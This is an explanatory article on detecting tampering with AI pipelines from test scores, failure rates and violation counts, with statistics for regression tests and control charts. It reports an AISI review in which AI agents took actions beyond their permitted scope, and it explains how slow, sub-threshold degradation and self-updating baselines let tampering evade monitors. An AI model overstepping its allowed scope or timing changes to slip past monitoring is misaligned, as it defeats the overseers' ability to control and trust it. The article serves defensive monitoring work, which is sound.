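# Detecting a compromised AI pipeline from its downstream effects

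## What a compromised pipeline is and what its outputs can reveal

An AI pipeline is everything that goes into a model's output: the training data, the training code, the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the prompts, the tools the model can call, the software that serves it to users, and the filters that screen inputs and outputs. A compromise is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a pipeline that alters what it does. If someone makes the same change by mistake, it is a fault.

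People who run or rely on an AI pipeline often cannot see most of its inner workings, but they can see results, such as a test score that drops, a task that fails more often, or a filter that catches less. How much can these results help them correctly conclude that somebody tampered with the pipeline?

Researchers study most tampering of this kind under the name adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It reasonably excludes design flaws that cause failures without an attacker, but an operator looking at a falling score has to consider them too, because at first a flaw and an attack can look the same.

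### The stages, and who can reach them

Large models train on text and images from across the web, and usually no single organisation controls all of it. Some publishers distribute a dataset only as a list of web addresses, so an outside attacker can buy some of the domains and put new content there. Later rounds of training use smaller sets of examples and ratings from many human contributors, any of whom could slip in bad ones. Insiders can tamper with the data even more easily. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning*, an article for practitioners, describes staff with ordinary access adding images of cancerous tumours labelled as benign to medical training sets, though it names no hospital or incident.

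Employees, suppliers and the maintainers of imported libraries can tamper with the training code. Small changes can be enough to compromise a model. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that changes only the randomness in training and can lower a model's accuracy on categories the attacker picks.

A pipeline can also be compromised through its model weights. Many organisations adapt a large general-purpose model from a supplier, so a malicious supplier can ship one with hidden behaviour. Researchers have shown that such behaviour can survive the customer's further training. They have also built language models that look harmless at full precision but turn harmful when the customer compresses them to run on cheaper hardware. A customer who tests only the original could therefore miss harmful behaviour in the compressed copy they deploy.

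After deployment, an attacker can compromise the pipeline through the prompt. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an outsider who can edit a web page the model reads can plant instructions there. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) is text in a company's files, and an employee with access can rewrite it. Employees with access can also alter the serving software and the filters. Anyone who can edit the tests or the scoring code can hide tampering in the rest of the pipeline.

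An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it act through tools, may have permission to edit any part of the pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues note that security research on agents is still at an early stage. They discuss agents that outsiders hijack, but not agents that tamper without being hijacked. An agent of the second kind has an insider's access, since it can reach the same files as an employee with the same permissions. It may be harder to establish whether an agent's edit was deliberate than whether a person's was, which matters when someone later has to tell a compromise from a fault.

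Tricking an intact model with a clever question is also an attack, but it is a different problem because it changes nothing in the pipeline.

### What the attacker wants

An attacker who changes a pipeline's behaviour usually has one of three aims:

- **General degradation** makes the system worse across the board. Example: a spam filter learns from junk mail stuffed with everyday words, and starts blocking everyday mail.
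- **Targeted compromise** changes behaviour on chosen inputs and leaves the rest intact. Example: a virus scanner passes one family of malware and catches the others.
- **A backdoor** is a targeted compromise that acts only when a trigger chosen by the attacker is present. Example: a face-recognition system names the wrong person whenever a certain sticker is in the picture.

The NIST taxonomy calls the first an availability attack and classes the other two as integrity attacks. Whether an attack depends on a trigger matters a lot to anyone watching outputs. A scanner that misses one malware family will eventually encounter that family in ordinary traffic, but a backdoor can stay inactive until the attacker sends the trigger.

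Some attacks also fall between general and targeted, affecting a whole subgroup of inputs. The attacker needs poisoned examples in proportion to the subgroup's size, and damage to a larger subgroup shows up more in an average.

Vassilev and colleagues write that attacks that degrade a model's general performance are "usually detectable" from standard metrics, such as accuracy or recall (the share of bad items a classifier flags), because they cause a large drop in those metrics. This is close to true by definition, since a large drop is easy to see. They give no detection rate or minimum size of drop, and they make the claim in their chapter on predictive models, which sort or score things, rather than the one on models that write text. The claim fits an attacker who wants to make a filter useless and doesn't mind being noticed, but it is little evidence about one who lowers performance by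 a fraction of a point each month.

They add that catching the attack this late may be less desirable than preventing it during training. One of their examples of an availability attack also does not fit the rule well. Industrial plants use detectors that learn from operating data to spot cyberattacks, and operators retrain them as the plant's normal readings shift. An attacker who feeds in certain false readings before a retraining can make the detector miss a later attack. The plant's staff would then see fewer alarms, which would look like an improvement.

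For targeted poisoning the same authors offer no such comfort. They call it "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

### Watching outputs and looking inside

Direct inspection means examining the data, the code or the weights. A downstream signal is anything measured on a pipeline's outputs or their consequences, such as a test score, a complaint rate or a count of blocked messages. Many people have only downstream signals. A customer of a hosted model sends text and gets text back, while the provider keeps the weights and the training data. A reviewer may read thousands of a model's answers but have no access to its training examples. A team that uses a supplier's classifier gets a label for each item and perhaps a confidence score.

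*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on 87 papers and three NIST workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. One gap it identifies is a lack of direct visibility into models and their data, partly because of commercial secrecy and legal limits. Activity logs may hold personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and contracts with business customers may include privacy promises. Even without these limits, developers and hosts each hold only some of the information.

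Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams had to find a hidden objective in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. This is a second-hand account of one team in one exercise, so it shows that lacking training data can be decisive, but not how often it is.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that even organisations with access to a model's weights may be unable to audit them the way they can often audit open-source software. Someone who downloads a model may therefore end up judging it by its outputs, much like someone who rents access to one.

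Outputs are also a poor guide to where a problem started. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini et al., 2026) divides a working system into five layers: data preparation, the model's own predictions, agent behaviour where there is any, the computing infrastructure, and the application people use. Visible damage can begin before the model, inside it, in the serving software or after it. An error in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that has nothing wrong with it. The system can also stay online and return valid-looking answers while their quality falls, so the usual alarms for crashes and slow responses don't go off.

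The evidence that monitoring catches such problems is limited. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 sources, none of which covered the entire system. Of the 78 that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine included an evaluation in live production.

### The argument in five premises

Getting from a downstream signal to a correct verdict of tampering takes an argument with five premises:

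1. The tampering changes the pipeline's behaviour.
2. The change falls within something that somebody measures.
3. The change exceeds ordinary variation.
4. A person sees the alarm, or the bad output itself.
5. That person can rule out innocent causes.

In this invented example, an online marketplace rents a fraud classifier from a supplier. Each month its staff run the classifier on 1,000 listings that investigators have newly confirmed as fraudulent. Over the past year it has normally flagged about 900, and the count has stayed between 880 and 920. Then someone at the supplier relabels training data so that fake phone listings pass as genuine. Phones make up a tenth of the fraud, so the next count is about 810. An analyst gets the alert, rules out a new kind of fraud, a broken data feed and a botched update, and correctly concludes that someone tampered. All five premises held in this case.

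If the supplier's routine data cleaning removes the altered labels, the labels were still tampered with, but the classifier works as well as ever and its outputs contain no trace of the tampering.

Or suppose the monthly test covers clothes and furniture but no phones. Many fake phones get through, but the count stays at 900. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, notes that failures often occur in a small subset of inputs and don't show up in overall metrics.

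The third premise fails if the insider protects only one phone model that accounts for 1% of the fraud. The classifier then misses about nine more cases in a thousand, and a count of 891 looks like any other month's. Whether a count looks normal depends on the baseline, the record of normal behaviour that people compare new measurements with. A customer without a baseline can't tell whether 891, or even 810, is unusually low. Generative models make the baseline noisier because the same request can produce different results on different runs.

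The fourth can fail even when the count drops to 810, simply because the alert goes to the inbox of someone who left in the spring.

The fifth is harder than it looks. If the supplier shipped a planned update in the same week, the analyst may wrongly blame the update and close the case, or accuse the supplier of sabotage when the update was at fault. Leest and colleagues give an example with no attacker, in which page visits by younger users suddenly drop in the data behind a model that predicts which customers will leave. A marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which requires no action. A competitor's flash sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a silent change in the data format, together with out-of-date inputs, may have corrupted the feed, which then needs repair. The statistical alert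 alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, and a saboteur's edit to the same feed could also trigger it. To identify the cause, an engineer has to compare error logs, records of how fresh the data is, campaign dates and market news. A customer of a hosted model has few of these for the provider's side of the pipeline.

The argument needs all five premises to be true, so their probabilities multiply. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold together only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80% is made up for illustration, but whatever the real figures are, a strong premise can't make up for a weak one.

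A dashboard with no alerts doesn't rule out tampering, because the tampering may have failed at any of the first three steps. People also sometimes learn of a compromise from something other than the outputs, such as a tip-off or a file that fails a signature check.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is an alert raised when nothing has changed beyond ordinary variation. A miss is a real change that triggers no alert. Detection delay is the time from the start of a change to the alert. An alert caused by a fault is not a false alarm by this definition, because the pipeline's behaviour did change. It becomes a mistake only if someone attributes the change to an attack.

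The marketplace can reduce false alarms by lowering its alarm line, but it will then usually take longer to detect tampering. If the classifier catches 90% of fraud, the monthly count will still vary by chance, typically by nine or ten either way (the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 9.5), depending on which listings come up. An alarm set for any count below 890 would go off in roughly one normal month out of seven, while one set for counts below 870 would almost never go off in a normal month. If tampering cuts the true catch rate to 88%, the marketplace would detect it in the first month about four times in five with the line at 890. With the line at 870, the alarm would fail to go off in about 85% of months, and the first alarm would take six or seven months on average.

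If a strict threshold produces too many false alarms, people stop paying attention to them. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among the main complaints of practitioners, who find that badly set thresholds and standard statistical tests raise too many alerts. Too many false alarms under the third premise therefore damage the fourth.

Some of the delay comes from waiting for the right answers, wherever the threshold is set. Scoring a classifier requires those answers, and Rao and colleagues report that in live use they are often late, expensive or missing. The marketplace can only test on fraud that investigators have already confirmed. If buyers take six weeks to complain about a phone that never arrived, the monthly count is already six weeks behind.

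## Score drops: when an evaluation harness can catch a regression

An evaluation harness is software that runs a fixed set of tests on each version of a system and scores the results. Teams use one to catch regressions, or falls in measured quality from one version or period to the next. The marketplace in the earlier example could compare each month's count with a year of normal months, but a team with a harness often has only one score for the old version and one for the new. Each score contains some chance error, and the difference between them contains both errors.

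### The error in a score and in a difference

Suppose a system passes a share p of n test items. If the items are a random sample of the tasks people care about, the standard error (the typical gap between the measured pass rate and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For two independent runs, the squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

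Suppose the old version passes 80% of 500 items and the new version passes 77%. The scores have standard errors of about 1.8 and 1.9 percentage points, and their difference has one of about 2.6, so the three-point drop is about 1.2 standard errors. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce a drop at least this large about one time in eight. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only if it is at least about two standard errors, because chance alone would produce a difference that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

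Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives these formulas for language models and notes that developers rarely publish standard errors with their scores. He also warns that the simple formula fails when test items come in groups. A reading test may ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get most of them wrong. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that the correct standard error for Anthropic's models was about three times what the simple formula gave. A team using the simple formula there would repeatedly mistake random score drops for regressions.

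### Comparing the same items

The calculation above doesn't use the fact that both versions answered the same 500 items. Suppose 25 items that used to pass now fail, 10 that used to fail now pass, and the results for the other 465 are unchanged. The net loss is 15 items, or three points, as in the first calculation.

Quinn McNemar showed in 1947 that only the items that changed matter for this comparison. If the new version is no worse, an item that flips is equally likely to go either way. With 35 flips, the gap between the two counts would typically be about √35 ≈ 5.9. The actual gap is 15, so McNemar's test gives (25 − 10)/√35 ≈ 2.5 standard errors. An exact calculation agrees, since a fair coin tossed 35 times comes up heads 25 or more times only about once in 120 tries. The same three-point drop is now fairly strong evidence of a regression, without any extra tests.

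In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used an exact, one-sided form of this test to check whether compressing open language models to make them cheaper to run had damaged them. They ran six benchmarks, with about 25,000 items in total, on a small Llama model, and five of the six, with about 20,000 items, on a larger one. Storing the small model's working memory at lower precision lowered its score by 0.79 points. The probability of a drop at least that large if the model were no worse (the p-value) was about 0.00002. An older rule of thumb, which treats any drop of up to two points as negligible, would have missed it.

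The same change lowered the larger model's score by 0.29 points, and Kübler and colleagues say their method can "confidently" attribute drops of this size to real damage. That seems too strong. They combined the benchmarks in three ways, which gave p-values of 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and they flagged a model if any p-value fell below 0.05. In the worst case this rule raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, and they applied it to 13 altered models. The simplest of their three tests would also miss a true drop of 0.3 points about one time in three, even with 20,000 items.

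Their three tests catch different kinds of damage. One compressed version of the small model lost only 0.11 points overall, which looked like chance when they pooled all the items (p = 0.21), but a test based on the worst single benchmark gave p = 0.014. Checking each benchmark as well as the total therefore helps, provided the significance threshold accounts for the number of benchmarks checked.

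### How many items a harness needs

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real drop of a given size. With two separate samples of items, a team needs about 2,900 items per version for 80% power to detect a fall from 80% to 77%. If both versions answer the same items and 7% of results flip, as in the example, about 600 items are enough. The table uses the same assumptions throughout, with a 5% false-alarm rate that includes both apparent rises and apparent falls.

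| Fall from a pass rate of 80% | Items per version, separate samples | Items, same set for both versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,100 | 210 |
| 3 points | 2,900 | 600 |
| 1 point | 26,000 | 5,500 |
| 0.3 points | 280,000 | 61,000 |

Halving the size of a drop roughly quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Most test suites therefore can't detect an attacker who lowers performance by a fraction of a point at each release, as long as the team compares each release only with the one before it. Ten drops of 0.3 points could each go unnoticed and add up to three points. A team can avoid this by comparing every release with the same old version, but the protection lasts only while that reference stays unchanged. *AgentLens* (2026) describes an evaluation system for coding agents that works this way, comparing each candidate with a reference run and flagging statistically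 significant changes.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test. In his worked example, detecting a three-point difference on shared questions takes 969, but he makes an arithmetic slip. Under his assumptions, the variance should be 1/12 instead of 1/9, which reduces the number to about 730. His recommendation is still sensible as a round number.

When more questions are hard to write, a team can ask the same ones several times and average the results. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, asking each question ten times cuts the smallest reliably detectable difference from about 13 points to 7 or 8. The gain levels off because averaging reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against another common fix, turning down the model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks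 words). The model may then always get a question right if it would otherwise do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it would otherwise be right 40% of the time. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature triples the smallest variance the test can reach.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results never change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of 12,032 questions with a little randomness added, and 5,604 questions gave the same result every time. The remaining questions still contained 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. Dropping the stable questions works well for detecting accidental damage, which mostly affects questions the model was already unsure of, but it may miss sabotage, because an attacker can make a model fail on questions it used to get right every time.

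### What else moves a score

A statistically significant drop shows that something got worse between two runs. The cause could be anything that differed between them, including things unrelated to the model.

Kübler and colleagues ran one model twice with the same command, normally at temperature zero, and 1.3% of the results still flipped. Changing the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Processors round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order gives slightly different totals, and small differences can grow until the model picks another word. The flips mostly cancelled out, and the overall score never moved by more than 0.14 points, though one benchmark moved by 0.53. Kübler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models that reason at length before answering varied by up to 9% under supposedly harmless changes.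 A team can measure its own noise by running the unchanged version twice.

Faults in serving software can lower scores far more than rounding does. In the same experiments, the score of a heavily compressed version of the larger Llama model fell from 57% to 18%. A spot check of the same compressed model on different serving software showed a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in the first program. An operator who saw only the score might well have blamed whoever supplied the compressed model.

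A coding agent's benchmark score depends heavily on the software that connects the model to its tools. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares GPT models in OpenAI's own agent program, Codex CLI, with the same models in a plain command-line setup. The models consistently scored higher in Codex CLI, by 4% for GPT-5.4 and up to 25% for GPT-5. An engineer who edits the agent software can therefore change the score substantially without changing the model.

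Ordinary software tests don't catch this kind of regression. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines Qwen Code CLI, an open-source coding agent, and finds releases that passed all their functional tests but made the agent less effective or more wasteful. The project has more than 300 tests that check whether the program runs correctly, but none that measure how many of a representative set of coding problems the agent solves. The second of the five premises failed here because nobody was measuring what had changed.

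Records of each step an agent took can help explain a drop in its score. *AgentLens* reports one comparison in which an automated judge with the full record could see that the agent program had crashed, whereas the score alone would have shown only a poor final answer.

A harness can also miss a regression because of its grader. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, grades by running tests automatically. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of software projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written patches, and reported that many patches that pass the automated grader would not get into the real projects. If tampering made an agent's code messier but the tests still passed, the score would not change. OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks of a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and its automated review flagged 200 of them (27.4%)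 as broken. If a broken task rejects correct solutions, an agent fails it both before and after a decline, so the task adds to the cost of the evaluation without helping to detect the decline.

In 2023, a drop in GPT-4's test scores started a well-known dispute about what such drops mean. Researchers tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, in March and again in June. Its accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%, according to the summary in *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia et al., 2026). Many readers took this as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse. Critics objected that the model's default answer had changed and that it had lost no ability. A model that cannot test for primes and always says "prime" scores 100% on a list of primes and 0% on a list of other numbers. If an update makes it always say "not prime", the two scores swap, even though its ability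 has not changed. On a list that is half primes, it scores 50% with either answer.

This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 became less capable. It matters less to someone looking for tampering, because a changed default is still a change in behaviour, and a company whose product relied on the old answers would still have a problem. To tell a changed default from a loss of capability, a tester has to report the errors on each type of item separately.

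### Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem

In early March 2026 Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code, its coding agent, had become worse. Its April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces the decline to three changes that Anthropic's own staff had made. There was no attack, but an insider could have made any of them on purpose, so the case gives some idea of what a well-resourced company's tests can catch.

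On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. It did so because long thinking had sometimes made the program look frozen. Internal tests had caught the regression, showing slightly lower quality at medium effort, but the company accepted that in return for speed. Users objected, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, 34 days later.

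On 26 March, engineers shipped an update that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. The update had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had sat idle for over an hour, so a test that runs without a break would not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed it on 10 April.

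On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Staff had tested the change for several weeks and seen no regression in the evaluations they ran. During the investigation, they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did (ablation). One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

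The first set of evaluations may have missed the drop because it didn't cover the kind of work that the word limit harmed, or because it had too few items. The postmortem gives neither the number of items nor a standard error, so outsiders can't tell which. Without those figures, it's also hard to judge whether the 3% drop was due to chance. A team that runs 20 independent evaluations, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, will get at least one false alarm about 64% of the time. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and deleting one line of a prompt takes little work even if the alarm is false.

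The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic writes that it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use initially reproduced the problems. It says reports and reproducible examples from users made the fixes possible. Some users also had logs from those weeks, which the next section covers along with failure rates. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to roll out risky changes gradually, and to have more staff use the same version as the public.

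Anthropic could also check a list of its known changes, which its customers could not do as easily. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had pointed to its public changelog before acknowledging the three missteps. One user quoted by InfoQ (2026) complained that a company shouldn't change the system prompt without notice after publishing benchmark scores based on an older one. A customer who doesn't know when the prompt changed doesn't know which scores belong in the baseline. InfoQ adds that users raised another possible cause that the postmortem leaves out, namely that Claude Code hands some subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

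### Public trackers

Several groups independent of the model developers now test commercial models every day and publish the results. One of them, MarginLab, built a tracker for Claude Code after Anthropic described an earlier set of faults in September 2025. According to the news article *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the tracker runs 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro each day, using the same program that customers use. A one-day change must reach about 13.8 points to be significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week, with 350 results, and to 2.3 points over a month, with 1,400 results.

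These thresholds suggest which regressions the tracker could have detected in spring 2026. The word limit was in place for four days, or about 200 test runs, which is enough to detect a change of about seven points but not a 3% drop. The idle-session bug would not have affected tasks that run without a break. The lower reasoning effort lasted long enough for a fall of two or three points to show, if the effect was that large on these tasks and the tracker used the default setting. Anthropic also rolled back a separate fault in Claude Code on 28 January, two days after introducing it, which allowed 100 runs, enough to reveal a fall of about ten points.

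Daily testing also produces false alarms. At a 5% threshold, a tracker that checks every day will report about 18 significant changes a year in a system that never changes, and about half of them will look like declines. AI Stupid Level (2026), another public tracker, uses a Page-Hinkley detector, which adds up small departures from the running average and raises an alarm when the total gets too large. This method is better at catching small, lasting declines than judging each day alone. With about 50 days of history, it had found no sustained decline in Claude Opus 5. However, when one set of tests is missing or out of date, the site drops it from the combined score and reweights the others, so the score can move when the model has not changed.

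*GardenBench* covers everyday tasks such as naming birds and reading transit maps. Its software puts about 100 questions to models from seven companies, most of them daily, and a full run costs about $50. In two weeks of August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, and their ranking changed from day to day. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues take such swings as a sign that models may improve and degrade after release, but chance is a simpler explanation. With 100 questions, a score near 73% has a standard error of about four points. Asking the same questions each day removes part of that error, but the rest could easily reorder two models that are one point apart. *GardenBench* reports no lasting trend in any model over those two weeks.

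In Cummins-Mburu and colleagues' July trial run, GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to get worse within days, and on 29 July OpenAI announced that it had changed the model. The researchers say only that the change may explain the dip, and one episode on a test this small can't support much more than that.

### Alternatives to test scores

A customer who only wants to know whether a hosted model has changed can find out much more cheaply. Some providers return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes sending a very short prompt every hour and watching for shifts in these numbers. The paper compares this method with one based on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using slightly altered models. Each method was scored by how often it ranked an altered model as more suspicious than an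 unaltered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The short-prompt method scored 0.915 and the MMLU method 0.878, with overlapping margins of error. The short-prompt method cost $0.14 a year and the MMLU method $332.

The researchers then followed 189 hosted models from ten providers for more than four months. They detected nine likely changes across 14 models from one provider, Fireworks, or about two per model per year. Some of these may have been upgrades or harmless technical adjustments, since a shift in log probabilities doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse. A customer could run the cheap method regularly and, when it detects a change, run a full test on the same items as before.

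Developers with access to a model's weights can monitor its internal activity, but this may not reveal damage sooner than testing its outputs. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, tested this on one small model by deliberately damaging its training in three ways. A common internal measure is supposed to fall when a model deteriorates, but it rose when Wang trained the model repeatedly on the same few examples. A monitor watching only for a fall would have identified the worst version as the healthiest. A monitor that tracked rises and falls in several measures detected all three kinds of damage in every trial. However, it detected damage earlier than a simple output test, which measured how well the model predicts text it has not trained on, in only one of nine trials.

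## Rising failure rates and boundary-violation counts

An evaluation harness covers only the tasks it contains. Once a system is in use, its operators also have records of failures in real work, including crashed jobs, abandoned tasks and boundary violations. A boundary violation is a recorded action outside what the operators allow, such as touching a forbidden file or stopping before the task is done. These records cover far more than a test suite and take little effort to collect, but the conditions aren't constant, since users may bring more work or harder work one week than the week before.

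### Counts and rates

A count is the number of events in a period. A rate is that count divided by the number of opportunities for the event, which statisticians call the exposure.

Take an invented company whose coding agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, with about 50 actions (edits, commands, searches) in each. Its monitoring software records an average of 10 violations a day, which is one for every 200 tasks or one for every 10,000 actions. Then the average rises to 13. Any of these changes could produce that rise while the agent behaves exactly as it did before:

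| What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More traffic | 2,000 tasks a day | 2,600 tasks a day |
| Longer tasks | 50 actions per task | 65 actions per task |
| A new rule | The agent may edit a shared settings file, and does so three times a day | The same edits break a rule |
| A more sensitive detector | Software records 10 of 20 real violations | Software records 13 of 20 |

Dividing by the number of tasks corrects for extra traffic but not for longer tasks, which still raise the rate per task from 0.5% to 0.65%. Dividing by the number of actions corrects for both. No denominator corrects for a new rule or a better detector, because the company is now counting something different. An engineer has to apply the new rules and detector to the stored logs from the old weeks.

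Rates can also hide a real change. Suppose the agent does 1,000 difficult tasks a day with 10 violations, a rate of 1%. The company then gives it another 1,000 trivial tasks, which produce none, and at the same time somebody tampers with the agent so that the difficult tasks produce 15. The overall rate falls to 0.75%. Separate rates for each kind of task would reveal the problem. (A count can also fall because the monitor is failing, which the next section covers.)

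### Control charts

After correcting for exposure, the company still has to decide how high a count must be before anyone investigates. Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in 1924 for this kind of decision in manufacturing. The chart plots a measurement over time around a centre line, with limits usually set three standard deviations above and below it. A point outside the limits is a reason to look for a specific cause.

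If violations happen independently and at a constant average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With a mean of 10, the standard deviation is about 3.2, and the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, is about 19.5. The alarm therefore goes off on any day with 20 or more violations.

| True average per day | Chance of 20 or more on a given day | Average wait for an alarm |
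|---|---|---|
| 10 (normal) | 0.35% | 290 days |
| 13 | 4.3% | 23 days |
| 20 | 53% | 2 days |

This alarm is very good at detecting a doubling but poor at detecting a rise to 13 violations a day. It would take an average of 23 days to detect the smaller rise, during which the agent would commit about 70 extra violations, and about one time in nine it would take more than 50 days. Lowering the threshold to 17 would cut the average wait to six days, but the company would then get a false alarm every 37 days on average.

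The alarm limit has to vary with the number of tasks. On a day with 2,600 tasks, the company should expect 13 violations from a healthy agent, so that day's limit is 24.

### The cumulative sum chart

The daily alarm uses only that day's count. Three days in a row with 17, 18 and 16 violations would not trigger it, though together they are strong evidence of a rise. In 1954 E. S. Page published the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up the evidence from successive days. The Page-Hinkley detector mentioned in the previous section is closely related to it.

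The chart keeps one running total, S, which starts at zero. Each day the software updates it by this rule:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k)

Here x is today's count and k is an allowance, set between the normal average and the raised average the company wants to detect. For averages of 10 and 13, an allowance of 11.5 works well. The software subtracts 11.5 from the day's count, adds the result to the total, and replaces any negative total with zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, 14 in this example.

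| Day | Count | Count − 11.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 15 | +3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 9 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16 | +4.5 | 6 |
| 6 | 13 | +1.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 10 | −1.5 | 6 |
| 8 | 17 | +5.5 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 12 | +0.5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 | +3.5 | 15.5 (alarm) |

No single day in the table reaches 20, so the daily alarm would not have gone off. While the true average is 10, the total tends to fall by 1.5 a day and keeps returning to zero. The total tends to climb by 1.5 a day once the average rises to 13. Without the floor at zero, a quiet month would push the total far below zero, and a later rise would have to make up that deficit before it could trigger an alarm.

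A well-known formula estimates how long the best possible chart takes to detect a change:

average delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) / divergence

The divergence measures how much evidence an average day provides once the change has happened. A count of x is 1.3ˣ × e⁻³ times as likely with a true average of 13 as with a true average of 10. The logarithm of that ratio is 0.262x − 3, which is positive for counts of 12 or more, so 11.5 is a good allowance. If the true average is 13, the logarithm averages 0.262 × 13 − 3 ≈ 0.41 a day. With one false alarm in 290 days, the delay is about ln(290)/0.41 ≈ 14 days.

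That figure is too pessimistic for this example because the formula is a first-order approximation, accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare. A finer approximation that includes the omitted terms gives a delay of about nine days, with a false alarm roughly every 300 days. The CUSUM therefore detects the rise to 13 in less than half the time the daily alarm needs, with about the same rate of false alarms. It detects a doubling in slightly more than two days, so the company loses almost no time in that case.

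An attacker can still delay detection by tampering more slowly. If tampering adds only one violation a day, the new average of 11 is below the allowance, and this CUSUM would take about 50 days to raise an alarm, compared with more than 100 for the daily alarm.

### When violations come in clusters

All these figures assume that violations are independent, but often they aren't, because one confused session can produce several. Suppose violations always come in pairs, with an average of five pairs a day. The mean is still 10, but reaching 20 takes only ten pairs, which happens by chance about once in 31 days instead of once in 290.

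AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found clusters of this kind in its own tests of AI agents. After an alert led it to declare a security incident, it reviewed 122 test runs and identified 19 actions beyond the permitted scope. All 19 came from 10 runs, and AISI notes that they "were not separate incidents". Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in the same run.

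Treating the 19 actions as independent would exaggerate the evidence against Mythos 5. If they were independent and the two models were equally prone to overstep, Sol would have two or fewer of them only about once in 630 tries. Counted by run, Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of 43 and Sol in 1 of 35, a gap that would arise by chance about once in 58 tries. That evidence is roughly ten times weaker, but it is still fairly good evidence that the models differ, provided they had similar tasks.

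The company can avoid most of this problem by counting sessions with at least one violation instead of every violation. It can also set its limits from the spread of past daily counts, rather than assuming that the standard deviation is the square root of the mean.

### Baselines that update themselves

The alarm line of 20 depends on a normal average of 10, and normal averages change as a business grows. Many monitoring systems therefore recalculate the baseline from recent data, such as the last 30 days. This reduces false alarms, but a slow enough change becomes part of the baseline.

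If tampering steadily raises violations from 10 a day to 20 over a year, a 30-day average trails the true level by only about 0.4 violations a day, so each new count looks ordinary compared with the previous month. An alarm based on that average would go off once or twice that year, about as often as it would without tampering. An alarm set at a fixed 20 violations a day would go off about once every eight days by mid-year and every other day by the end.

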